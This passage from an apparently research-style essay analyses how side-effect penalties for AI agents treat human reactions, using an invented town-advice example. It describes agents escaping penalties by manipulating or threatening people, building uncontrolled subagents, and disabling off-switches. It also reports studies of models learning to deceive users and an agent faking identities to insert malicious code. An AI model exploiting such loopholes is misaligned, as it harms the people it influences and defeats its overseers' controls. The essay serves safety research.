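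The agent's incentive for rebuilding comes from the task reward, not the exemption, because 5 of the 15 points depend on what people do after reading. If the reward depended only on the text, and the text were worth 10 points, the rebuilding answer would only tie with the full one. The exemption removes the penalty that would have outweighed those 5 points.

The same thing happens if the designer rewards the agent for mended leaks. With every reaction counted, an agent that lost $x$ points whenever the town failed to act gained from pressing the council only if $x$ was greater than 19λ. With reactions exempt, its expected score is

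$$10 - \lambda - x + p\,x,$$

where $p$ is again the probability that the town acts. This rises with $p$ for any $x$ above zero. Even a small reward for results therefore gives the agent a reason to press the council, and the penalty does nothing to oppose it.

The exemption also penalizes an agent less for acting through people than through machinery. Suppose the town had connected the agent to enough equipment to rebuild the network by itself. All 101 units of change would then be direct footprint, and the agent would score −35.5. If it instead persuades the council to order the same work, it scores 14.5, which is 50 points higher even though the same pipes are laid.

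This is scapegoating, in which an agent escapes its penalty by getting other people to produce the effects. Turner concludes that the penalty becomes useless to the extent that M can manipulate H. He argues that if M can reach H only through what H perceives, M can threaten H with something very bad unless H carries out M's plan. If M isn't limited in this way, he argues, it can coerce H more directly.

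This rule penalizes successful threats especially lightly. If the agent told the council that it would shut off the water to the hospital, doing so would be a large direct effect and would add to the penalty. But if the council gave in, the agent would never have to carry out the threat. The penalty would count only a few more lines of text, because the council's compliance would be a human reaction and therefore exempt.

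Turner names two cases in which the exemption seems safe. An agent whose goals are already good appears to stay good, and protects things from other people only as far as its own plan requires. An agent also gains no new reason to interfere with a person known to be indifferent between all outcomes, since nobody can threaten or tempt such a person. Neither case helps a designer much, because people are not indifferent and an agent with good goals has less need of a side-effect penalty. The penalty exists for agents whose goals may be wrong, and Turner says that these generally stay about as dangerous as before.

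### A vase broken at gunpoint

Turner concluded that side-effect penalties lie on a continuum between two failures, and that moving away from one means moving towards the other. He therefore did not regard scapegoating as a mistake that better formulas would fix. A penalty that compares the world with how it would be if the machine had done nothing makes the machine responsible for everything that follows, which gives it a reason to take away other people's freedom to act. A penalty that exempts what people do treats them as incorruptible, which gives the machine a reason to corrupt them.

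Krakovna saw the same danger and called the incentive to work through people "potentially very bad". She wondered whether a designer could combine the two comparisons to avoid the trade-off, but didn't say how.

Turner raises the central difficulty near the end of the post. A machine might force a person at gunpoint to break a vase, or it might do something after which the person decides to break one for their own reasons. Turner asks how a designer could tell these cases apart without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable.

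His construction can't distinguish H breaking the vase out of fear from H breaking it on a whim. In both cases, M acts at one step and H breaks the vase at a later one. H's action appears in both simulations for that later step, so the breakage cancels. The comparison with inaction can't distinguish the cases either, because it counts the breakage against M in both. The cases differ in how M's action led to H's decision, and a list of effects doesn't include that.

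Turner doubted that a penalty could reliably stop an agent from killing people or otherwise removing them, and pointed out that other kinds of coercion would remain. If a designer tried to forbid the worst forms of influence one at a time, the agent could still use others. In the town example, an agent banned from making threats could inflate its estimate of next year's repair bill, and if false statements were also banned, it could select true ones that would frighten the council.

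Turner ended up slightly more pessimistic about finding a concise solution that avoids difficult value judgements, though he had worked on the problem only briefly and thought he had probably missed more promising ideas. He guessed that a solution might resemble the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. The continuum is therefore a conjecture based on the formulas he tried, and he did not prove that every possible penalty must lie on it. The gunpoint question is harder to dismiss, because any penalty that treats the two vases differently needs information besides who acted and what broke.

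### Building a machine instead of persuading a person

An agent can also escape some penalties without involving people, by building another machine to do the work. Stuart Armstrong makes this argument in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), using a small grid world.

Armstrong's agent earns its reward when a robot reaches a blue button. Its penalty depends on how soon it could get a red button pressed if it tried. This is an attainable utility penalty with a single auxiliary reward. In one version, the penalty counts only increases in that ability. The short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one, so taking it would raise the penalty, and the agent has to take a long detour.

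But the agent can also assemble a second robot, a subagent, from nearby parts and send it down the short corridor. The subagent quickly reaches the blue button. The penalty stays at zero because the formula measures how soon the agent could get the red button pressed, and the agent is still where it started.

This works only if the agent gives up control of the subagent. If the subagent would obey a shouted "go south", the agent could have the red button pressed at any moment, which would increase the agent's own ability. So the agent builds a subagent that won't take such orders.

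The obvious fix is to also ask what the subagent could do, but Armstrong objects that a subagent need not be able to make choices. It could be a mindless device that moves in a straight line, or even a boulder that the agent has set rolling. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn towards the red button, and Armstrong sees no clear difference between a boulder that can't turn because of its momentum and a robot that can't turn because of its program.

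The trick stops working if the subagent actually presses the red button, because the agent's expected reward from that button would then rise and the penalty would count the increase. In Armstrong's example, a ban on having the power to do something becomes a weaker ban on doing it. The trick also works less well against a penalty for losing abilities. If the agent has to give its own legs to the subagent, it can no longer walk to the red button, and that loss adds to the penalty. Relative reachability counts only losses, so with an inaction baseline it holds up better than attainable utility, which tries to limit the agent's power. Naiff and Goel reach the same conclusion in their review, and judge that the remaining restrictions are too loose to stop an agent from gaining power.

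The stepwise inaction baseline is easier to evade. An agent that does nothing at the current step matches its baseline, so its penalty at that step is zero. Once the subagent is running, the agent can do nothing forever while the subagent does the work. The agent could be penalized only for building the subagent, and Armstrong shows how to program the subagent so that building it leaves the agent's measured ability unchanged. Rollouts that simulate an idle agent restore some restrictions, because the subagent can't tell a simulated idle agent from a real one.

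A persuaded council resembles a subagent in some ways. It does work the agent would otherwise have to do itself, and the agent doesn't fully control it. The agent in the grid world has to give up control deliberately to escape its penalty, but an agent that advises a town never had full control over the council.

The subagent and the council also differ in ways that matter for the penalty. The agent has to build the subagent, which takes parts, time and a series of physical actions, any of which might add to the agent's footprint. The council already exists, so the agent only has to give it something to read. But the agent writes the subagent's program and can know exactly what it will do, while the council can turn the proposal down. People are also entitled to make up their own minds, and a designer may not want the agent to interfere, so there is a reason to exempt their reactions that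 doesn't apply to a robot the agent has just assembled.

Turner's construction depends on the designer correctly choosing which things count as players. If the list of players includes only people, the subagent is part of the environment, like the conveyor belt, and whatever it breaks counts against the agent that built it. If the list includes anything that responds to the agent, as Krakovna suggested to cover natural processes that react, the subagent's actions could be exempt too. Armstrong's boulder example suggests that a thing's behaviour won't always be enough to decide whether it belongs on the list.

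A reader of Armstrong's post proposed closing the loophole by deleting the baseline from the attainable-utility formula, since the baseline could mask a capable subagent. The reader then noticed that the agent would have a reason to stop anyone nearby from becoming too good at the auxiliary goal, which is clinginess again. The reader thought the formula fails because it doesn't distinguish humans from subagents, whereas in the real world people decide who is responsible through a complicated web of accountability. If a couple's son breaks a vase, for example, who is responsible depends partly on his age.

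Turner disagreed, and by then called responsibility "a red herring" in impact measurement. The stated goal of his 2018 construction had been to find the effects for which the machine is responsible, but he had come to think that a penalty should restrain the agent without first assigning responsibility.

### How well AI systems persuade people

Scapegoating matters in practice only if agents can change what people do. Recent experiments suggest that they can, and show how much an agent could achieve through people. None of the experiments tested an agent with a side-effect penalty, so they don't show how such an agent would behave.

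*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison with skilled humans. The researchers ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with either an AI model or a human persuader. They weren't told which they were talking to. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and a control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

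The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters. Each had reached at least the semifinals of a leading international contest, and four were world champions. They helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 percentage points more than the control conversation did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Many of the debaters then had about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. When they returned, the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

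The advantage seems to come mainly from how much information the models can supply. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, their advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims predicted the change in attitude better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. An exaggerated repair bill might therefore persuade a council as easily as a correct one.

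The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had collected for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation. This fading limits how much one conversation can change someone's lasting opinions, but it would protect the town less, because a council needs to be convinced only until it votes. The crews may have taken up the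 old pipes by the time its members have second thoughts.

The stakes were also low, and the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers. A council deciding on a large building project would have its own engineers, opponents and budget, and the experiments don't show how much harder it would be to persuade. Still, if the penalty exempts human reactions, the agent can gain from using even a little persuasive power. Suppose its text earns 10 points whether it proposes repairs or rebuilding, it earns 5 more if the town rebuilds, and the town otherwise makes the ordinary repairs. If $q$ is the probability of rebuilding, the agent's expected score is $9.5 + 5q$. Raising $q$ by five percentage points, another invented figure, adds 0.25 points, and the agent loses nothing if it tries and fails. If every reaction counted, the same increase would lower its expected score by 1.75 points.

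### Learning to influence people without being told to

Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their models to persuade. An agent that advises a town would have no such instruction, so it matters whether training alone can teach a model to influence people. An early experiment suggests that it can. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model by current standards, on approval from simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. Over several rounds, training made the model more likely to give the kinds of reply that received a thumbs up and less likely to give those that received a thumbs down.

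In one setting, the user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Simulated users who went ahead had a good experience, which raised the ratings they gave later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users chose the harmful action much more often. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic. But as with the rebuilding answer, part of the model's reward depended on what a person did after reading its advice.

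In another setting, the user asked the model to book a ticket, and the booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This stopped the false claims, but the trained model began to talk users out of booking at all, for example by asking if they really wanted to travel in such weather. This is close to the discouraging answer in the town. The reward gave the model an incentive to make people lose interest, and the filter didn't catch the way it did so.

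Even when only 2% of the simulated users responded to manipulation by giving better ratings, the model learned to recognize them and behaved properly with almost everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change. This is a practical worry for a designer who exempts human reactions from the penalty, because an agent that pressed only the most persuadable council member would look harmless in most of its conversations.

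The users were simulated, and the results depend on how they were programmed to respond. Larger models of the time, with up to 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly. The experiment shows that a reward tied to people's responses can produce manipulation that nobody asked for, at least when some people reward it, but it is weak evidence of how often this would happen with real users.

Agents have since tried to influence real people without being told to. Khaleej Times' *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (2026) describes a case from a cybersecurity test that the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in August 2026. With the developers' usual safety filters switched off, an agent invented several online identities to get the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code, which a human reviewer refused.

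## How existing penalties already count or ignore human reactions

Most published side-effect penalties contain no rule about human reactions, but their baseline and deviation measure still determine how much those reactions count. Designers chose both for other reasons, usually to keep an agent from breaking objects such as vases. The baseline determines whether a reaction that comes weeks later still appears as a difference between the two worlds being compared. The deviation measure determines the size of that difference, which under some measures is close to zero no matter how many streets a town digs up in response.

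### When the town acts a month later

Suppose each time step is one day. The agent gives the town the full answer on day 0, the council debates it for a month, and the crews start digging on day 30. The direct footprint is still 1, and the human reaction is still 20.

With a stepwise inaction baseline and no rollout, the two worlds differ on day 0 only by the text, so the deviation is 1. After that the agent does nothing, so the two worlds match. By day 29 the town is about to dig in the comparison world too, so the digging adds nothing to the deviation. The total deviation is 1 and the score is 9.5, the same as if the designer had chosen to exempt human reactions.

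Adding an inaction rollout gives the opposite result. Crews are in the streets on day 30 in the simulation that starts after the agent answers, but not in the one that starts after it gives no answer, so the deviation on day 0 is 21 and the score is −0.5. Turner's 2018 rule avoids this because its simulations idle people as well as the agent, while an ordinary rollout idles only the agent.

The length of the rollout matters too. If the designer compares the two simulations at a single future step, as Turner and colleagues do, the repairs count on day 40 but not on day 20. Krakovna and colleagues use an average discounted by γ per step, so if the repairs last, the deviation in the town's units is

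$$1 + 20\,\gamma^{30}.$$

With γ = 0.99, the deviation is about 15.8 and the full answer scores 2.1. With γ = 0.9, the deviation is about 1.8 and the score is 9.1. The discount also gives the agent a reason to delay people. At γ = 0.99, the deviation falls to about 2 if the town waits 300 days before digging, so the agent gains nearly 7 points by advising the council to postpone the work until next year's budget.

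An inaction baseline can count the repairs without a rollout. If the designer compares the town's final state with the state it would have reached without hearing from the agent, the deviation is again 21. But the agent can lower this deviation afterward. If it sends a second message on day 10 that talks the council out of the repairs, one unit of reaction remains, as with the discouraging answer, and the message itself has a negligible footprint.

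| Penalty (λ = 0.5) | Deviation if the repairs go ahead | Score | Deviation if the agent stops them on day 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise baseline, no rollout | 1 | 9.5 | 1 | 9.5 |
| Stepwise baseline, rollout past day 30 | 21 | −0.5 | 40 | −10 |
| Inaction baseline, final state only | 21 | −0.5 | 2 | 9 |

With the inaction baseline, stopping the repairs raises the agent's reward by 9.5 points. The gain could be far larger in practice, because the general formula of Lindner and colleagues applies the penalty at every step, so the agent would lose reward again each day the mended pipes stayed in the ground. With a stepwise baseline and a rollout, stopping the repairs lowers the agent's reward by 9.5 points. The agent already lost reward on day 0 for the predicted digging, and on day 10 it loses more for preventing 19 units of work.

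These figures are the same whether or not the repairs are a good idea. Suppose the agent discovers on day 10 that its map was wrong and the crews are about to dig up a main that doesn't need repair. If the agent calls them off, the stepwise penalty with a rollout still deducts 9.5 points.

### Combining the two comparisons

In her 2018 comments on Turner's rule, Krakovna explicitly included influence on people among the delayed effects she raised. She also saw a difficulty that longer simulations don't remove. In a vase factory, a conveyor belt may simply carry the vase to the next stage of production, so a penalty for putting it there would make no sense. Besides predicting where the belt goes, the penalty needs accurate causal information about the particular task, which she thought was a lot to ask. The same difficulty arises in the town, where the crews correspond to the belt and their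 digging to the next stage.

She also pointed out that the penalty would miss effects that are hard to model, which would give the agent a reason to act through them. Gossip and newspaper stories would be obvious channels.

Turner saw a trade-off between clinginess and scapegoating, whereas Krakovna suggested there might be one between offsetting and manipulation. A step-by-step comparison avoids offsetting but lets the agent manipulate people, while a comparison with complete inaction penalizes manipulation but can reward offsetting.

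She suggested combining the two comparisons but didn't propose a formula. The table allows a rough test of the idea. Suppose the designer averages the deviations from the stepwise baseline with a rollout and from the inaction baseline. If the repairs go ahead, both deviations are 21, so the average is 21. If the agent stops the repairs on day 10, the deviations are 40 and 2, which also average 21, so the agent no longer gains or loses by reversing the town's decision. Getting the town to rebuild its network still brings a large penalty, because the deviation is 101 from both baselines.

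So the average removes late offsetting, at least with these figures. But the penalty still counts every reaction, so an answer that discourages the town from the outset scores better than the full answer.

### The baseline trade-off

Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), argues in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that even a stepwise baseline with rollouts mishandles some delayed effects, because it gives the agent no reason to undo them.

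In one example, the agent drives a car along a straight road towards a goal. If it accelerates and then does nothing, the car will run a red light and hit a pedestrian. The rollout penalizes the agent for the collision when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. Once the car is moving, the collision is the default outcome, so letting it happen adds no further penalty, and stopping would probably lose the agent reward. The inaction baseline does give the agent a reason to brake, because it compares the outcome with a world where the car never moved and the pedestrian is unharmed.

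Undoing an effect is therefore sometimes desirable. Vika says this depends on whether the effect is part of the task's objective. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again, since the open door is only a means of getting to the shop. An agent whose task is to rescue a vase from a belt should not put it back on the belt. The stepwise baseline discourages undoing in both cases, while the inaction baseline encourages it.

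Her preferred solution is to keep the inaction baseline and use the task reward to protect the result. The agent might earn a point for every state in which the vase is intact, so it would lose more points than it saved by putting the vase back. In the town, the designer would have to make the mended leaks worth more than the 9.5 points that the agent can save by stopping the repairs. Above that same value, an agent that loses when the town does nothing starts to gain by pressing the council.

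Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this solution. A reward for the finished state that is large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore that state's harmful side effects. Many tasks never reach a finished state, and keeping a water network in good repair is surely one of them. An agent that keeps earning reward after completing its task also has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

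If the reward can't protect the result, Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward. For the town, the effect would depend on when the grader awards the 10 points. If the agent earns them on day 0, as soon as the text arrives, the comparison world from then on is a town that has read the answer and is going to act on it, so talking the council out of the repairs would add a new deviation. If the agent earns them only after the leaks are mended, the comparison world until then is a town with no answer, and stopping the repairs still reduces the penalty.

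One reader of the post asked whether a baseline should also include a value judgement, since letting a pedestrian die feels different from leaving a door alone. Krakovna replied that the baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. It is meant to filter out effects the agent didn't cause.

Comparing an agent's action with doing nothing works poorly when people rely on the agent, because doing nothing may then be the harmful choice. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where inaction probably means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues add that if the car crashes in the comparison world, the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. The same problem can arise when an agent gives advice. Suppose crews have opened a water main and are waiting for the agent to tell them which valve to close. If the agent says nothing, the street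 floods. A stepwise baseline already includes that flood, so bad advice that causes the same flood adds nothing to the penalty.

### The sushi experiment

The best-known experiment on how baselines affect an agent's treatment of people is the sushi world of Krakovna and colleagues. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square while a belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry person. It can reach the goal in the same number of steps whether it leaves the dish alone or knocks it off the belt by stepping into the dish's square. Both routes earn the same reward, so even a small penalty can determine which one the agent takes.

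Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 episodes with each combination of baseline and deviation measure and averaged the results over 20 random starts. They scaled performance so that 1 meant reaching the goal without interfering and 0 meant taking the sushi. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, because it usually left the sushi alone by chance. With the starting state as the baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0, worse than the agent with no penalty. With either inaction baseline, they scored close to 1.

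A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline state, did not cause interference even with the starting-state baseline. This was only because the agent could never restore the starting state, whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and did not affect which route the agent chose.

The starting-state result also holds in the town example. Suppose the crews' routine work again comes to 40 units. An answer that gives the full advice but also halts all work on the network scored −10.5 with an inaction baseline. With a starting-state baseline it would score 9.5, while the full answer alone would score −20.5, because the town changes least when nobody works.

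The experiment cannot settle whether a penalty should count people's reactions, because its "human" doesn't react to anything and eats whatever arrives at the end of the belt. In the notation used earlier, $h(o)$ and $h(\varnothing)$ are the same, so the results are identical whether or not the penalty counts human reactions. The experiment does show that an inaction baseline can stop an agent from interfering with something a person was going to do anyway. A test of whether to count reactions would need a diner who reads the agent's recommendation and then decides what to order.

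### Measuring what the agent can do

The units used so far in the town example describe changes in the world. Relative reachability and attainable utility instead count a human reaction only if it changes what the agent itself can reach or achieve.

Suppose the designer picks five auxiliary reward functions and the agent could earn between 0 and 100 on each. The town rebuilds its whole network, which changes one of those values by 2. The average change is 0.4, and at λ = 0.5 the agent loses 0.2 points. Now suppose the council is so pleased with the full answer that it gives the agent control of the valves. Three of the values rise by 50, the average change is 30, and the agent loses 15 points. These figures are also invented, but they show why an attainable utility penalty might be close to zero for years of digging yet large when someone gives the agent a password.

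Turner partly intends this. Commenting on Vika's post, he distinguishes between using a side-effect penalty to stop an advanced agent from gaining catastrophic amounts of power and using it to prevent ordinary damage such as broken vases. He cares mostly about power, and thinks the simplest workable design only has to keep the AI from gaining much of it. He concedes that attainable utility would miss vases broken on the other side of the planet, because they never affect how much reward the agent could get. A neighbouring town that copies the plan without checking its own pipes would be a similar case.

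Koen Holtman, another commenter, was less willing to leave other people out. He argued that power-seeking becomes catastrophic mainly when at least two power-seeking parties with imperfectly aligned goals interact, so researchers need models with at least two players. The rebuilt network supports his view, because the agent gains little power of its own but a persuaded council can do great damage.

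A penalty's effect also depends on whether it counts gains as well as losses. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents that could disable their own off-switch. With an inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losing abilities disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change in ability left it alone. An idle agent gets shut down in that world, so staying on is a gain, which a losses-only penalty doesn't penalize. Nor would it penalize the council's gift of the valves. But penalizing gains can also discourage useful changes.

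### Measuring what other people can do

A designer can also ask how the agent's actions affect other people's prospects. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, define negative side effects by what they do to the agency of others, and compute plans that keep such effects to a minimum. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, apply a similar idea to reinforcement learning. When the agent finishes in state $s'$, it receives an extra term for how well others can do from there. In the version closest to a side-effect penalty, its final reward is

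$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'),\,V(s_0)\big).$$

Here $r_1$ is the agent's own task reward and $s_0$ is the starting state. Each $V$ gives the return someone could expect from a given state, and $P(V)$ expresses the agent's uncertainty about who comes next and what they want. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ weigh the agent's interests against those of others. Because the formula takes the smaller of the two values, the agent loses reward for leaving people worse off than at the start but gains none for leaving them better off. A second version drops this limit and also rewards the agent for leaving people better off.

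Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the version that rewards help. In their simulated kitchen, one agent cooks and another uses the kitchen afterwards. The table lists the extra steps for the cooking agent, then for the next agent, with negative numbers for steps saved.

| What the first agent's reward includes | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its current task only | 0, next agent fails | 0, next agent fails | 0, next agent fails | 0, 0 |
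| Also its own possible future tasks | 1, 0 | 1, next agent fails | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Also the next agent's tasks | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

The peanut column shows that a measure of the agent's own abilities misses other people's needs. The next cook has an allergy and needs a disinfected kitchen, but an agent that imagines only itself returning cleans up without disinfecting. In the salt experiment, a tall agent puts the salt on the top shelf, where another tall agent could easily reach it.

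In these experiments the other agents act only after the first has finished, and they follow fixed policies. An earlier version, by Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), also lets two agents work at once with a single key to a workshop. With the caring coefficient below about 0.011, the first agent keeps the key and scores −24, while the other scores −123 because it can't finish its task. Slightly above that value, the first agent takes one extra step to return the key, and the other's score rises to −33. A coefficient above 1 makes the first agent wait its turn, which only reverses the two scores, to −33 for the first agent and −25 for the other.

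Clinginess can return when an agent gives a lot of weight to other agents' losses. In another test, a gardener loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through the garden on the way to the exit. An agent that gives the gardener's loss a small weight takes the long way round. With ten times that weight, the agent gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the long way too.

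### Whether options escape both failures

In the town example, the result depends on when the designer takes the measurement and on whether it records what people could do or how well they are likely to fare. Suppose the town has money for ten other projects. Mending the leaks uses up the money for one of them, and rebuilding the network uses up the money for eight. Each lost project counts as 5 units.

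| Output (invented figures, λ = 0.5) | Score if the designer measures options on day 0 | Score if the designer measures options after the town has acted |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 9.5 | 7 |
| Discouraging answer | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Rebuilding answer | 14.5 | −5.5 |

On day 0 the council can still choose any option, so no answer has removed one, and the scores are the same as when the penalty exempts human reactions. After the town has acted, the agent loses reward for options the town chose to give up, so the discouraging answer is ahead again. The full answer still scores much higher than it does when every reaction counts in full.

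Expected return gives a more promising result. If the designer estimates on day 0 how well the town will fare by its own goals, the penalty counts rebuilding that would leave the town worse off but not useful repairs. With no credit for improvements, the full answer and the discouraging answer tie at 9.5. A small credit would put the full answer ahead, but it would also give the agent a reason to pressure the council.

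This nearly avoids both failures, but only because the measure already contains a good account of what the town wants. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't say how to obtain a realistic account, and they warn that an inaccurate one could lead the agent to do harm. They also note that different people's returns may be on very different scales, which makes them hard to add up. An agent that loses reward only when it finishes may have a reason never to finish. They prove that it will finish under certain conditions, including a negative reward for every step.

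Measuring people's prospects can help distinguish someone who breaks a vase at gunpoint from someone who breaks it on a whim, which a list of effects couldn't do. Only the first person has lost something before touching the vase, because refusing has become dangerous. A measure taken after the agent acts but before the person responds can register that loss. It would work less well for an exaggerated repair bill, which leaves the council with every option it had before.

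### Measuring what people know

Klassen and colleagues extend the kitchen method to cover what people know. The person can't see inside closed cupboards and doesn't watch the robot at work. Their value function depends on both the state of the world and what the person has observed, so a false belief lowers the expected return if it leads the person to act badly.

In three experiments, the robot needs utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another. An ordinary robot leaves everything in whichever cupboard is quickest, so a person looking for the dishes loses 7 points. A person who won't check a second cupboard never finds them. A robot that takes the person's knowledge into account loses 4 points by putting everything back where the person expects it. In another experiment, the robot walks around a "Wet Floor" sign instead of knocking it over, because someone who doesn't see the sign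 will slip.

The last experiment is more troubling if the agent is an adviser. A cupboard contains expired food, and a person who sees it will eat it, not knowing it has expired, and fall ill. The robot takes an extra step to close the door. That is sensible in a kitchen, but the robot has protected the person by hiding something true. An agent that advises a town would have the same reason to withhold a correct map of the leaks if it predicted that the council would misuse the map.

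Klassen and colleagues note that the method cannot directly penalize false beliefs, only the losses that follow from them. If an exaggerated repair bill led the council to mend pipes and the council was better off as a result, the agent would not be penalized for the exaggeration. They also wrote the person's possible policies by hand, and they list psychologically realistic models of belief as an open problem.

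### Making human power the goal

Recent proposals go further and make people's abilities the agent's main objective. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) defines power as the ability to pursue diverse goals and adds it up across people and over time, disfavouring inequality and risk. The metric accounts for people's limited rationality and for social norms. The agent maximizes it "softly", meaning that it favours better actions without always choosing the best one. The paper suggests that this might be safer than pursuing a utility function directly.

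*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) expects that such an agent would probably have many desirable incentives and some less desirable ones. One concern is that people could come to depend on the agent. A town that can get any leak found within a minute has more power today, but could be helpless if the system failed. The paper suggests making the agent assume a small chance that it will later start acting at random, or even reducing people's power, so that it has a reason to prepare people to manage without it.

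The objective has no inaction baseline, and it counts a human reaction only by its effect on people's future abilities. An agent that is trying to increase people's power has no general reason to keep them idle, but it has a reason to influence them whenever it predicts that their own choices would leave them with less. For example, the council might want to spend its money on a festival, and the metric would have to weigh that choice against the roads and pipes the money could have bought.

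Whose power the agent protects also matters. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied assistants that help one user in a grid world shared with a bystander. The assistant reduced the bystander's ability to act in between 27% and 96% of the generated worlds, and the outcome depended strongly on the assistant's objective and capability. If the town's agent served only the council, it might recommend diverting water from a village downstream, and a measure of the council's options would not include the village's loss.

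Counting options can also miss the loss of one option when another replaces it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent could swap the sushi on the belt for a vase without changing its own empowerment, a standard measure of control over future states. Similarly, a council that lost the power to refuse a project but gained access to a new loan might appear no worse off in a count of its options.

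### Measuring reactions in a real population

All of these penalties compare what people do after hearing from the agent with what they would have done otherwise. Outside a grid world, the most direct way to measure that difference is a randomized trial. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory biology with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. Of the novices with AI, 5.2% completed the work, compared with 6.6% of those without.

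Every inaction baseline needs an observation of what people do when the agent says nothing. The group without AI provides one, so nobody has to guess whether people would give up or look for help elsewhere. But the trial also shows how imprecise such an observation can be. If the two groups were about equal in size, the percentages amount to four successes in one group and five in the other, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of several points in either direction. A deviation measure that counted any difference, up or down, would record an impact of 1.4 percentage points even though the AI may have had no effect.

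A completion rate is also weak evidence of what people did differently along the way. Two groups could fail equally often after following different advice, and a penalty based on the final result would count the advice as having no effect. The town's case is harder still because a single council cannot be in both groups. A designer could randomize the agent's answers across many towns and learn the average reaction, but the penalty for one answer to one town would still depend on a prediction.

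## Exempting the consequences the task was meant to have

The town asked for advice because it wants its leaks fixed, so a designer might exempt the repairs from the penalty and keep it for everything else. The repairs would then be a permitted consequence, meaning a further effect of completing the task that the designer wants and doesn't want penalized. But it is hard to write a rule that identifies such consequences before anyone has seen the agent's answer.

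### Effects that follow from the finished task

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) suggested that cause and effect might be used to decide which consequences to exempt. In one example, an AI system builds a house for a homeless family. The system shouldn't tear down neighbouring houses for materials, but the family's life should improve once they have somewhere to live. A penalty on all change doesn't distinguish between these effects, and could even give the system a reason to keep the family out of the finished house.

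They call the improvement in the family's life a follow-on effect because it is causally downstream of the finished house. They propose identifying such effects with causal counterfactuals, which set one variable in a causal model to a chosen value, leave everything upstream of it unchanged, and recalculate everything downstream.

Taylor and colleagues give no formula, but the calculation might work like this. Let $F(a, g)$ be the world that results when the agent does $a$ and the model sets the goal to $g$, with 1 for a finished house and 0 for no house. The follow-on effects are the difference between $F(a,1)$ and $F(a,0)$. The penalty covers what is left:

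$$d\big(F(a, 0),\; F(\varnothing, 0)\big)$$

The new house is missing from both of these worlds, so the penalty doesn't count the family's better life. It does count the destruction of the neighbours' houses, which are missing from only one of the worlds.

Taylor and colleagues admit that follow-on effects and intended effects don't match perfectly. If the house later collapses because of a bad design, that is a follow-on effect nobody intended. The money spent on materials isn't a follow-on effect, but everyone accepts it. They therefore propose that the system also ask its operator about possible effects.

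Lindner and colleagues suggest a similar rule to prevent harmful offsetting. The agent may not interfere with anything directly downstream of the goal in the causal graph, but it may undo its other effects. For example, it could close a door it opened on the way to the shop, but it could not put a rescued vase back on the belt. They leave open how to extend the rule to tasks without a distinct goal state.

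For an agent that gives advice, the result depends on when the task counts as finished. If it is finished once the council has the text, everything the town does afterwards, including rebuilding the network, is a follow-on effect. The rebuilding answer then scores 14.5 and the full answer 9.5, the same as when the penalty ignores human reactions. If the task is finished only when the leaks are mended, the digging and spending come before the goal, like the materials for the house. The penalty then counts all 20 units, and the full answer falls back to −0.5 while the discouraging answer scores 9. So the causal rule can produce either of the original failures.

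### Paint that goes on replicating

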